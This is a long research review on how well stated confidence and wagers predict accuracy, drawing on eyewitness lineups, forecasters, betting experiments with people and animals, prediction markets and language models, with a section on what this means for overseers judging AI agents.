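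Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There are five fillers for every suspect, so 17 filler picks suggest that about three of the suspects picked were innocent. That leaves 69 correct picks out of 72, or 96%. A fuller version of this calculation put accuracy at 97% for high confidence, 87% for medium and 64% for low, close to the results with staged crimes.

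The calculation assumes that innocent suspects attract no more mistaken choices than fillers. To check, the researchers gave 49 people who hadn't seen the crimes a description of each suspect and asked them to find the suspect in 30 of the lineups. They succeeded 18% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. This check can't detect a suspect who resembles the culprit in ways the description leaves out. If innocent suspects drew three times as many mistaken choices as the average filler, the same calculation would give about ten errors among the 72, or 86% accuracy. Independent evidence against the suspect was also more common when witnesses were more confident, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

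Wixted and colleagues also fitted a signal detection model, which explains why confidence and accuracy might go together. In the model, each face in the lineup seems familiar to some degree, and the culprit's tends to seem most familiar. The witness picks the most familiar face if its familiarity passes a threshold, and reports high confidence if it passes a higher one, so the choice and the confidence depend on the same memory. The researchers first tried the model on 908 people who had met a stranger in a park or shopping mall and later looked for that person in a lineup. The model correctly estimated accuracy at each level of confidence, even without information on which lineups contained the stranger.

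For Houston, the model estimated that only 35% of lineups contained the culprit. Most experiments use 50%, and the difference affects what a given level of confidence means. If witnesses otherwise behave as they did in the 15 experiments, Bayes' rule gives these figures:

| Share of lineups that contain the culprit | Accuracy at high confidence | Accuracy at low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
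| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

A detective who puts people in lineups on a hunch therefore makes even very confident identifications less reliable. In a 2011 survey, more than a third of American crime investigators thought they needed no evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup.

### How feedback inflates confidence

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson testified with complete confidence that Ronald Cotton had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When she first picked out his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and her confidence grew. In a 2000 newspaper article, she recalled being completely sure from the start.

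In 1998, Wells and Bradfield found that a casual remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" strongly raised the confidence of witnesses who had picked the wrong person. The witnesses were asked how confident they had been when they chose, before they heard the remark, so the feedback had changed their memory of their earlier confidence. It also led them to report a better view of the culprit and closer attention to the crime. Most denied that the remark had influenced them, but they were influenced just as much as the others. The effect appeared even when experimenters delayed the feedback by 48 hours, according to the NSF, the US science agency that funded the work.

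A later review of many such experiments found that confirming feedback raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. Accurate witnesses' confidence rose less, perhaps because it had less room to rise. If both groups had risen equally, their ranking would have stayed the same and a court could have corrected for the inflation. If accurate witnesses start out one standard deviation more confident than mistaken ones, and confidence follows a bell curve in both groups, the AUROC is about 0.76. Feedback that raises mistaken witnesses' confidence by one standard deviation and accurate witnesses' confidence by half of one would then lower the AUROC to about 0.64.

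### The dispute over real cases

Some psychologists think the new findings have led people to trust eyewitnesses' confidence too much. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that a hesitant first identification is a warning sign and that confidence expressed in court is unreliable. But they object to the claim that a confident first identification is nearly always right in real cases, and to the use of the DNA exonerations to support it.

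Garrett had obtained the trial records for 161 of those cases. In 91 of them, the records showed that the witness had at first picked someone else or nobody, had said early on that they never saw the culprit's face, or remembered having been unsure at first. Wixted told a New York jury in 2019 that in all 91 cases the witness had made clear on the first test that they weren't confident. In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, he took the cases as a sign that the witnesses were right to feel uncertain while their memories were fresh.

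Berkowitz and colleagues reply that the witnesses were recalling their initial confidence, often years later, and that only 34 of the 161 said they had been unsure. Lawyers may have brought up only the most glaring problems. Feedback tends to erase the memory of doubt, so the witnesses who still remembered being unsure probably had been. In the other 70 cases, the records don't show whether the witnesses were hesitant or certain at first. The exonerations therefore can't establish how often a confident first identification is wrong.

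The critics also point out that a witness's memory can go wrong before the lineup. A shop assistant who sees a suspect's photograph in the newspaper may later recognise the face and be sure that it belongs to the attacker. In the National Registry of Exonerations, 703 cases involved mistaken eyewitnesses, and in 46% of these an eyewitness's memory had first made the innocent person a suspect. A witness's ability to recognise faces matters too. Among people who are poor at it, those who said they were 100% confident were right only about 60% of the time.

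In *Doing right by the eyewitness evidence*, Wixted, Mickes and colleagues (2021) reply that they never claimed "confidence trumps all". They say jurors made that mistake in the DNA cases. In an earlier exchange, Wixted had complained that critics offered no direct evidence that first tests under imperfect conditions are unreliable in real cases. But the experiments with biased lineups show that one common imperfection is harmful, and there is no record of real cases that could show the opposite. Laura Mickes and Steven Clark, who both worked on the Houston study, go further than Wixted and Wells in a commentary with Scott Gronlund, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. They argue that confidence remains informative even under imperfect conditions, and that a jury may learn more from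 it than from knowing whether the procedure was pristine.

Imperfect conditions are common. *Reasons to doubt the reliability of eyewitness memory* cites a survey of more than 600 American police agencies, which used double-blind lineups and asked explicitly about confidence less than a third of the time. The two camps have worked together on one practical problem, the confident mistakes that witnesses make after seeing several lineups. UCSB SAGE Center's *Eyewitness Memory is Reliable but the Criminal Justice System is Not* notes that Wixted and Wells published joint work on it in 2021 with Elizabeth Loftus, one of the critics.

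### Forecasters, physicians and political experts

How well confidence indicates accuracy also depends on the task. In *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, Olsson and Juslin (2002) found that people who had seen a culprit could be fairly well calibrated. People who had only heard the culprit's voice were overconfident and less accurate, even when the task was easy.

Experts differ just as much in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. American weather forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found these probabilities very well calibrated. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, asked doctors how likely it was that patients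 with a cough had pneumonia, and compared the estimates with X-rays. Patients given higher estimates had pneumonia more often, but even among those given estimates of almost 90%, fewer than one in five had it.

*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports on forecasts collected from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and roughly a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen. Simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, did about as well as the experts or better.

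Feedback is the usual explanation for the difference. A weather forecaster learns within a day or so whether it rained, makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year, and can't easily argue with the result. A doctor may never find out what happened to a patient who went home. A political forecast can take years to resolve, and Tetlock's experts often excused failures by saying they had been nearly right or merely early. But feedback may not explain the whole difference. Weather forecasters also have good physical models, and pneumonia is rare among people with a cough, which makes its probability easy to overestimate.

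Feedback helps forecasters because they find out whether it rained. It misleads witnesses when a police officer says "good" because their choice matches the officer's own suspicion, since the officer doesn't know whether the choice was right. Someone who learns from this kind of agreement will become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, found that people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Olsson and Juslin found that overconfidence in witnesses also varied with difficulty. The effect arises because confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose someone says 75% on every question and is right 75% of the time overall,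 with 90% right on the easy half and 60% right on the hard half. That person is 15 points underconfident on the easy half and 15 points overconfident on the hard half. Part of the effect can therefore be a by-product of sorting questions by how people did on them. Either way, a correction worked out on easy work will leave an overseer with too much trust in answers to hard work.

### What carries over to AI agents

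Most of the conditions for a fair lineup have a plausible counterpart in tests of an AI agent, whether the agent states its confidence as a percentage or stakes resources on its answer.

| Condition for a lineup | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| One suspect among fillers | Include options that the overseer knows to be wrong |
| The suspect doesn't stand out | Make the wrong options as plausible as the one under test |
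| A warning that the culprit may be absent | Allow "none of these" as an answer |
| An officer who doesn't know the suspect | Keep the expected answer out of the prompt |
| Confidence recorded at once | Save the percentage or stake before anyone reacts to the answer |

Fillers could be particularly valuable, because they let the Houston researchers estimate errors without knowing who was guilty. Suppose an agent has to choose the right repair for a faulty program from six candidates, and the overseer knows that five are broken. If the agent often bets heavily on one of those five, its heavy bets on the sixth deserve less trust too, even if nobody can yet check the sixth. As with lineups, this works only if the sixth candidate doesn't stand out for an irrelevant reason, such as being longer or more neatly written.

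An AI agent's first report is easier to preserve than a witness's, since a computer can log it exactly. It is also less special, because an overseer can restart the agent from the same point as often as necessary, and each run is a first test. A witness has only one first test, because seeing the suspect's face in the lineup changes the memory. Comparing an agent's runs may tell the overseer more about how firm an answer is. But a hundred runs of one model are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent witnesses, since a mistake from the model's training can recur in every run.

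Someone can also run a model several times and submit only the most confident answer. If the model states high confidence in a wrong answer on one run in ten, ten independent runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one such answer. An overseer would have to see all the runs to judge how much the stated confidence indicates about accuracy.

Weather forecasters improve as they see their results, but many agents start each task with no record of earlier ones. An agent can adjust to its past errors only if someone includes them in its prompt or trains the model on them. The overseer can instead keep the record and use it to correct the agent's stated confidence, but may need to do this separately for easy and difficult work because of the hard-easy effect.

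The largest doubt is where the confidence comes from. In the signal detection model, a witness's choice and confidence both depend on how familiar a face seems, so confidence is naturally linked to accuracy, though bad procedures weaken the link. A language model has learned from human writing how people sound when they are sure, and developers then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. It may sound like a confident expert because such wording is common in that kind of text. Researchers have to test each model, and test it again after further training, to find out whether its stated confidence also depends on whatever makes its answers right.

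## Wagers by people and animals on their own judgments

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people who claim to be certain but are wrong are only speaking loosely, in which case the prospect of a bet should make them more careful. Participants answered two-option questions, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and gave the odds that each answer was right. When they gave extreme odds, such as 50 to 1, they were wrong far more often than the odds implied.

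An experimenter then offered them a game based on these extreme answers. For each answer, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones. The participant would pay $1 for every wrong answer, and the experimenter would pay $1 for every red chip. Someone whose odds were accurate could expect to at least break even, because a red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, and answers given odds of 50 to 1 or better should be wrong no more often than that.

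Many participants agreed to bet. If one in ten of the answers they gave extreme odds on was wrong, they could expect to pay 10 cents per answer and receive about 2 cents, a loss of roughly $1.60 over 20 answers. They evidently believed the odds they gave, but that didn't make their answers more accurate. An overseer who treated their willingness to bet as evidence beyond the odds themselves would have counted the same mistaken belief twice.

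### Betting high or low after a decision

Participants in Fischhoff and his colleagues' game could only accept or refuse fixed terms, but in post-decision wagering people choose how much to bet. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed the method in 2007 as a measure of conscious awareness. A participant decides, for example, whether a faint shape appeared on a screen, and then bets a small or a large sum on being right. They win the sum if they were right and lose it if they were wrong.

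*Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) gives two reasons to have people bet on their judgments rather than ask them how confident or aware they are. People may not bother to report exactly how confident they are, and money gives them a reason to. They may also mean different things by "8 out of 10" or "aware", but to bet, they only need to understand how betting works.

The best-known participant was GY, a man with blindsight. He wasn't aware of seeing anything in part of his visual field, yet he could often judge correctly what was there. When he bet 1 or 2 on each judgment, he didn't consistently bet 2 on the correct ones, and Persaud and his colleagues concluded that he didn't know he was right. An overseer who rejected every low-bet answer would therefore have discarded many correct ones.

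Colin Clifford and colleagues pointed out that the bets in this design are at even odds, so a player who cares only about average winnings should bet the larger sum on even a weak hunch. Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, cite a test by Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher in which only two of more than 100 people adopted this strategy, even when encouraged to bet high. Wagers of this kind are therefore informative only because people don't bet in the way that would win them the most.

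Anil Seth objected on other grounds in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. He saw a wager as a judgment about one's own decision, not a direct measure of what one is conscious of. The distinction is very important for consciousness research but matters little to an overseer, who wants a judgment about the decision.

### Loss aversion

Schurger and Sher (2008) proposed that loss aversion explains why people bet low when they have nothing to gain by it. Losing a sum bothers most people more than winning the same sum pleases them. A low bet may therefore reflect a dislike of losing, which an observer could easily mistake for doubt.

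Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested this by varying the size of the larger bet. Thirteen people saw strings of four letters for a fraction of a second, decided whether each was a word, and bet on their decision. The small bet was always 50p, and the large one was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial from each block at random and settled the bet with real money.

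As the large bet grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognising words. A model with loss aversion fitted their choices much better than one without it, and on average they weighed losses 2.74 times as heavily as gains. With that weighting alone, a person needs to be 73% sure before the larger bet looks attractive, compared with 50% if they weighed gains and losses equally. In the model, the value of a gain also levels off faster than the pain of a loss as the sums increase, so people need more confidence to take a larger bet.

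For most of the stimuli, loss aversion did little more than make people more cautious. Their bets still ranked right answers above wrong ones, so an overseer could adjust for the caution. But for the hardest stimuli, the bets also became worse at separating right from wrong when the stakes were higher. The measure of separation that Fleming and Dolan used fell from 0.91 with £1 bets to 0.50 with £10 bets, which corresponds to a drop in AUROC from about 0.74 to 0.64 if confidence follows bell curves of equal width. Across all the stimuli, people bet high on a wrong answer or low on a right one 34% of the time in the £1 blocks and 45% of the time in the £10 blocks. This runs against the common intuition that people reveal more when more money is at risk, but the study had only 13 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and there is no settled explanation for it.

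The result also weakens the evidence from GY. He had bet high after 48% of his correct answers in the blind part of his visual field, which Persaud and his colleagues took as no better than chance. Fleming and Dolan point out that different stakes could have raised or lowered the percentage without any change in what GY saw.

In theory, an observer could measure each person's attitude to risk separately and correct their bets for it. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* describes an attempt with the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks and gradually learn which decks pay best. Risk aversion explained only part of how participants wagered. But their risk aversion in a separate test didn't correlate with their risk aversion in the card task. A correction based on dice rolls or lottery tickets might therefore be wrong for bets on a person's own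 judgments.

### Bets compared with ratings

The direct comparisons give little support to the idea that bets are more informative than stated confidence. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, had students memorise strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then decide whether new strings followed the same rules. Forty students bet one or two sweets on each decision. Thirty others said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Both groups got about two-thirds of the decisions right.

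A third group of 30 used no-loss gambling. After each decision, the student picked one of two shuffled cards, one of which was worth a sweet, and then chose whether to bet on the card or on the decision. A winning bet earned a sweet, and a losing bet took nothing away, so loss aversion cannot affect the choice. The method also gives "guessing" a clear meaning, which is that the student prefers a coin-flip to their own answer. The choice resembles a single step of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, with the lottery fixed at 50%.

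| How students showed confidence | Share of answers with high confidence | Extra accuracy of those answers | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting one or two sweets | 37% | 10.5 points | 0.55 |
| Saying "guess" or "sure" | 54% | 15.2 points | 0.59 |
| Betting on the answer or on a card | 72% | 17 points | 0.58 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the group averages, and all three values are low. The difference between bets and words was not statistically significant, so words may not have been better. But Dienes and Seth could rule out any sizeable advantage for betting, because the extra accuracy could have been at most 2 points higher with bets than with words.

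Students who were more averse to risk, as measured by what they would pay for a lottery ticket, also placed less informative bets. Dienes and Seth found no such link for no-loss gambling and no significant link for verbal confidence, although only 20 students in the verbal group took the lottery test. Using sweets as stakes doesn't seem to have made the bets less informative. When Persaud and his colleagues ran a similar task with bets of £1 and £2, judgments backed by high bets were 8 points more accurate than those backed by low bets, about the same difference as with sweets.

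Sandberg and colleagues used a finer scale. A computer showed a circle, square, diamond or triangle for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and then covered it with a pattern. Thirty-six people named the shape and then used a four-point scale. Twelve bet €5, €10, €15 or €20 in imaginary money on their answer, twelve rated their confidence in it, and twelve rated how clearly they had seen the shape.

Bets and confidence ratings predicted accuracy about equally well. One step up the scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.9 for bets and 3.8 for confidence, but by 6.3 for clarity. People who bet tended to choose €5 or €20 rather than the sums in between. Even answers with the lowest bet were right 42% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The figure was 37% for the lowest confidence rating and 28% for the lowest clarity rating.

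The groups were small, and real money might have changed the bets. Still, people did best when they described their evidence, in this case what they had seen, and left others to work out how likely the answer was. The usual contrast between words and bets leaves out this possibility. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that people who have to bet treat the task as a gamble, and bring in their feelings about risk and ideas about strategy.

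### Children and monkeys

Betting is useful with participants who can't use a confidence scale. Ted Ruffman and colleagues told stories to three-year-olds, asked them where a character would go to look for something, and had them bet counters, which they could exchange for stickers, on the possible places. Persaud recounts that the children tended to bet heavily on wrong predictions, even while their eyes moved to the right place.

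Dienes and Seth note that children's bets in this research responded to known chances, so the problem wasn't simply that they couldn't bet sensibly. Their bets matched what they said, while another behaviour, on which they staked nothing, was a better guide to the truth. A stake may therefore draw on the same faulty judgment as the statement it is supposed to check.

In experiments by Wendy Shields, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and others, rhesus monkeys that learned to bet tokens on their perceptual and memory judgments did better, betting more when they were right. But like GY and the adults in the shape experiment, the monkeys were well above chance even on their lowest bets. Dienes and Seth add that simple machine-learning programs can also learn to bet advantageously. Betting well on one's own answers therefore doesn't require a human sort of self-awareness, and may require only practice with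 feedback.

### Waiting time in rats

Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go to one of two ports, depending on which odour was stronger. A correct choice earned a drink of water after a delay, so a rat that waited was staking time on its choice. The rat could also give up and start a new trial, and rats did so more often when they were likely to have chosen wrongly.

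Armin Lak and colleagues (2014) turned this into a graded measure. They varied the delay unpredictably and, on a small share of correct trials, withheld the water to see how long the rat would stay. Rats waited longer after correct choices than after errors. They waited longest for easy mixtures when they had chosen correctly, and for hard mixtures when they had made an error.

That pattern shows that the rats' waiting times contained information about the particular decision, not just the difficulty of the mixture. A rat that merely recognised easy mixtures would wait just as long after a wrong choice as after a right one on the same mixture, and these rats didn't. When Lak and colleagues temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, waiting times predicted accuracy much less well, though the choices themselves stayed as accurate as before.

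A short calculation shows why waiting should follow the odds of being right. Suppose that reward delays have an average of τ seconds and that, if water is coming, it is equally likely to arrive at any moment. A rat begins with a probability p of having chosen correctly. Every second without water makes an error more likely, and the rat should leave once it could earn more by starting again. The best waiting time is then

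t = τ × (ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + c)

where c depends on the size of the reward and on how much the rat could earn elsewhere. If the average delay is 2 seconds, a rat that is 90% sure should wait about 3.6 seconds longer than one that is 60% sure, and a rat that is 99% sure should wait another 4.8 seconds. Waiting time can thus separate high levels of confidence that people often lump together at the top of a rating scale.

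An observer who doesn't know c can't turn one wait into a probability, because a thirsty rat, or one that can restart quickly, will wait for a different length of time at the same level of confidence. But the observer can compare a rat's waits under the same conditions to rank its answers by confidence. The task also avoids the main problem with wagers on a screen, since the rat's best policy is to wait longer when it is more confident. In post-decision wagering at even odds, the best policy is to always bet high, regardless of confidence.

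### Choosing which answers to give

People also take a risk whenever they could stay silent but choose to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, use the example of a witness who saw five people at an event. If she names three of them and stops, she has reported only 60% of the people she saw, but her report is completely accurate. If she adds a fourth person who wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75%.

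In one set of experiments, participants who could skip memory questions gave more accurate answers than those who had to answer every question. The advantage ranged from 61% to 89% when people produced their own answers, and from 15% to 38% when they chose from a list.

People were more selective about which questions they answered when errors were penalized more heavily. Under moderate terms, a wrong answer lost as much as a right one earned, so it was worth giving any answer that was more likely right than wrong. Under strict terms, a single wrong answer wiped out all the winnings. Someone who has nine coins and could win one more should then answer only if they are more than 90% sure. Participants were substantially more accurate under the strict terms, and a quarter of them made no errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers.

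Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, studied the same behaviour on questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, with a small or a large penalty for errors. According to Fleming and Dolan, scores fell when the penalty was larger because people became more reluctant to answer and withheld correct answers. A person's decision to answer therefore means little unless we know the penalty for a mistake, just as a bet means little unless we know the odds.

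A penalty for wrong answers can make people more selective, but it doesn't give them the ability to tell which of their memories are wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith call this ability monitoring, and they found that the benefit of withholding answers depends critically on it. Suppose someone has ten answers in mind, six of them right. With perfect monitoring, they withhold the four wrong ones and reach 100% accuracy. With no monitoring, they withhold four at random, and on average only 60% of the remaining answers are right, however severe the penalty. People can also give a vaguer answer instead of withholding one. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the framework to this choice of "grain size", as when a witness says "in the afternoon" because she isn't sure it was half past three.

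### Betting where one feels competent

These results are consistent with the view that people would bet according to their probabilities if the payoffs were right. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky challenged that view in *Preference and Belief* (1991). People answered questions, stated the probability that each answer was right, and then chose between betting on the answer and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. Someone who gave an answer an 80% probability, for instance, could bet on that answer or on a lottery with an 80% chance of winning.

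People preferred to bet on their own answers when they felt knowledgeable, and preferred a lottery with the same stated chance of winning when they didn't. Their choices therefore depended on more than the stated probability. People who knew a lot about football and little about politics preferred football bets to lotteries, and lotteries to political bets. Those who knew politics did the opposite. Some people would give up money to bet on their own judgment.

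Heath and Tversky explained this by credit and blame. An expert who bets in her field can take credit if she wins and blame bad luck if she loses. Someone who bets on a subject they know nothing about gets no credit for winning and looks foolish for losing. On this account, the size of a person's bet depends partly on how the result will reflect on them.

The feeling of competence could still be useful to an observer if it reflected something true that the stated probability had missed. But if someone is right only 70% of the time on answers they put at 80%, the lottery is the better bet, and preferring their own answers loses them money. Heath and Tversky doubted that one can safely infer beliefs from preferences between bets. In a report on his research from around that time, Tversky pointed to a large body of evidence that methods of questioning which ought to be equivalent draw systematically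 different responses from people. Betting is one such method, and there is no special reason to trust it over the others to show what a person really thinks.

### Markets with real and play money

Markets combine many people's stakes, which may cancel out some of the distortions. In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), Emile Servan-Schreiber, Justin Wolfers and colleagues asked whether the stakes have to be real, following more than 200 American football games on two markets. TradeSports used real money, while NewsFutures used play money and gave small cash prizes to its best traders.

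The researchers also entered both markets in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*). The play-money market finished the season in sixth place and the real-money market in eighth. Servan-Schreiber takes this to show that money "did not matter at all".

The gap between sixth and eighth is trivial, so the result is best read as a tie. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures and has made his living from prediction markets. The small prizes gave traders on the play-money site an incentive besides pride, and they could also have looked up the real-money prices. Servan-Schreiber reports a clearer win for Hypermind, his later play-money market, which was 16% and 17% more accurate than two real-money markets on political surprises such as Brexit and the 2016 American election. That comparison covers only four cases.

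His explanation for the tie is that when everyone starts with the same amount of play money, a trader can build up a large balance only by being right repeatedly, so big bets tend to come from people with good records. In a real-money market, a big bet may come from someone who was rich to begin with. By this argument, a stake in play money could be more informative than a stake in dollars, provided that nobody can top up their balance.

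Real losses don't seem to cure overconfidence quickly either. *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, by Wang, Friedman and Bowen, describes a laboratory market in which traders privately saw a few balls drawn from a bag, stated how likely the asset was to pay well, and then traded it. The experimenters could calculate the probability each trader should have stated, such as 69% after two black balls from one of the less reliable bags. Over 14 paid rounds, trading did little to reduce overconfidence. In the most realistic version, with experienced traders who didn't know how good the others' information was, the more overconfident traders made less money.

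### What traders say and what they hold

Prices in prediction markets are often accurate, but this doesn't show that traders' bets contain more information than their opinions. Jason Dana, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared bets and stated opinions from the same people in *Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?* (2019). Participants traded on geopolitical events, and before each trade they had to state how likely the event was on a scale from 0 to 100.

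Dana and colleagues used methods tested in earlier research to combine traders' stated probabilities, and the results were at least as accurate as the market prices. A forecast that used both was significantly more accurate than the prices alone. The stated probabilities therefore added information to the bets, even though economists often treat self-reports as the weaker evidence. An overseer usually has the reverse question, whether a bet adds information to a stated probability. The raw opinions needed processing, so the study doesn't show that any one trader's stated probability is better than that trader's bet.

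In most markets, nobody records traders' probabilities, but many traders post comments. *StakeBench* (Pei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) linked 560,876 comments from 2,261 completed markets to the positions the commenters held at the time. The comments came from Polymarket, which uses real money, and Manifold, which uses a play currency called Mana. The researchers then asked 15 language models to work out from the comments what the commenters had done.

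Models could often tell whether a commenter held any position, and the best did so 75% of the time. They were much worse at telling which side the commenter had bet on. When they gave an answer, they were right 51% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Most models did somewhat better on comments from the quarter of traders with the largest stakes than on those from the quarter with the smallest, but four of the 15 did worse. A simple program trained on the words in the comments got only 52% to 53% on the same task, so the comments may contain few clues about which way the traders had bet.

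The amounts traders bet weren't an especially good guide to the outcome either. Pei and colleagues added up the positions on each side and predicted the outcome with the larger total, which was right about 55% of the time. But a position depends on the price as well as on the trader's belief, so a large one can be a sensible bet on an unlikely outcome.

In the 48 hours after a comment, about 20% of traders added to their position, 27% reduced it and 6% switched sides. Some of those who sold may have changed their minds, while others may just have taken a profit.

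## Experiments in which language models place bets

Researchers can set the odds, ask a language model for a bet, and then ask it for a probability in a new conversation, where it has no memory of the bet. Researchers who study traders have to work with whatever bets and opinions people offer.

An early experiment used de Finetti's method almost unchanged. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) gave three models from 2024 a set of 187 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each model then had to offer fair betting odds that its answer was right, under the rule that the other person could take either side of a one-dollar bet.

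The odds were hard to interpret because the models seemed to use the word differently. GPT-4o offered even odds on 55% of its answers, although about two-thirds of its answers were right. GPT-4 Turbo never went above even odds, while Mistral Large 2 nearly always did. Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below one to make the models comparable, and found a significant link between odds and accuracy only in GPT-4o. The odds from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted whether the model would keep its answer when told to think again. Ordinary confidence scores were no better. On 250 logic problems, both GPT models gave every answer a score of 100, though roughly a third were wrong.

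### Bets on other models' answers

Todasco's pilot, from December 2025, fixed the odds and let the models choose how much to bet, which avoided the problem with the word "odds". Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is a prime number. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted which answers were right. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name.

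In one version, the three forecasters only answered yes or no. In the other, each started with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on every prediction, at even odds. The questions came in four rounds of 25. Each forecaster placed 150 bets per round and could not stake more than its bankroll in a round. After each round, the forecasters learned which answers had been right and how many coins they had left. Each forecaster completed the whole procedure three times, for a total of 5,400 bets across the three forecasters.

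| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 644 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 1,710 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 1,879 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 168 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Todasco concludes that stakes provide a "useful confidence signal for free", with no need to ask for probabilities.

This report's own rough calculation from the published counts gives an AUROC of about 0.62. When each of the 4,401 winning bets is paired with each of the 999 losing ones, the winning bet is in the higher stake band in 45% of the pairs. The two are in the same band in another 34%, and these ties count as half. The exact stakes might give a somewhat different value, because they would break the ties.

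That result is modest and falls within the range that Kumaran measured for stated confidence on other tasks. It is consistent with the 99% accuracy in the top band because that band holds only 3% of the bets. An overseer who accepted only those predictions would make very few mistakes but would still have to check the other 97%. The two lower bands hold more than half the bets, and accuracy was only two points higher in the one with stakes several times larger.

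### Rounds, bankrolls and strong models

Some of that 0.62 probably has nothing to do with judging particular answers. The forecasters got better as they saw results, with accuracy rising from 75.3% in the first round to 79.1%, 84.4% and 87.2% in the next three. Their bankrolls also grew, from 1 million coins to an average of 4.3 million before the last round. With 150 bets to cover, the average stake could be at most 6,667 coins in the first round but almost 29,000 in the last. The forecasters could therefore bet more in the rounds when they were more often right anyway. A stake that depended only on the round number would have had an AUROC of 0.58.

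The rounds can't explain the top band, because even in the last round only 87% of predictions were right. Differences between the answering models may explain much of it. Four of them answered 90 to 97 of the 100 questions correctly, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 38 correctly and Gemma 2 2B answered 22. Someone who predicted "right" for the four strong models and "wrong" for the two weak ones, without reading the questions, would have been correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the forecasters who placed bets.

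If that person also bet more on the strong models than on the weak ones, the stakes would have an AUROC of 0.73. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, who had to learn which models were strong. But an overseer who keeps records would also know which models were strong, and would learn little from bets that followed the same pattern. In all three of its betting runs, Grok predicted that every answer from the four strong models would be right. Todasco describes Qwen as placing its large bets on easy questions given to strong models.

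Some of the small bets are also a poor measure of doubt about particular answers. In the first round of one run, Qwen bet one coin on each of its 150 predictions. Those bets make up a sixth of the lowest band, and 70% of them were right. Qwen seems to have bet cautiously because the game was unfamiliar.

The forecasters' profits don't show that their bet sizing was useful. They finished with 6.7 million coins on average, while a bettor with the same accuracy who spread the whole bankroll evenly over each round's bets would have finished with about 7 million. This comparison doesn't prove the sizing was useless, because the forecasters may have kept some coins back.

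Having to bet may have made the forecasters slightly more accurate. Their accuracy was 2.4 points higher when they bet than when they only said yes or no, though the difference was not statistically significant. It also rose more over the four rounds when they bet, by 12.0 points compared with 2.9, partly because it started lower.

The pilot has two larger limitations for overseers. The forecasters bet on other models' answers, whereas an overseer usually wants to know how likely an agent's own answers are to be right. Todasco also didn't ask the forecasters to state their confidence, so we can't tell whether the stakes predicted accuracy better than stated percentages would have.

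### Bets against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' actions with their stated confidence, but not with whether the models were right. They asked seven models for their beliefs in one conversation and had them act in another. All three experiments found a gap between action and belief.

The first experiment began with a check that the models understood how to bet. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75, and had to maximise either its average winnings or its long-run growth, as in the Kelly rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash placed exactly the right bet every time. GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B always chose the right side but sometimes bet the wrong amount. Only Gemma 2 9B sometimes bet on the wrong side. The prompt for the growth version mistakenly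 recommended a $13.30 bet on "No" for someone who put the probability at 0.85 when the price was 0.75, whereas the Kelly rule gives $40. This mistake may have caused some of the errors in bet size.

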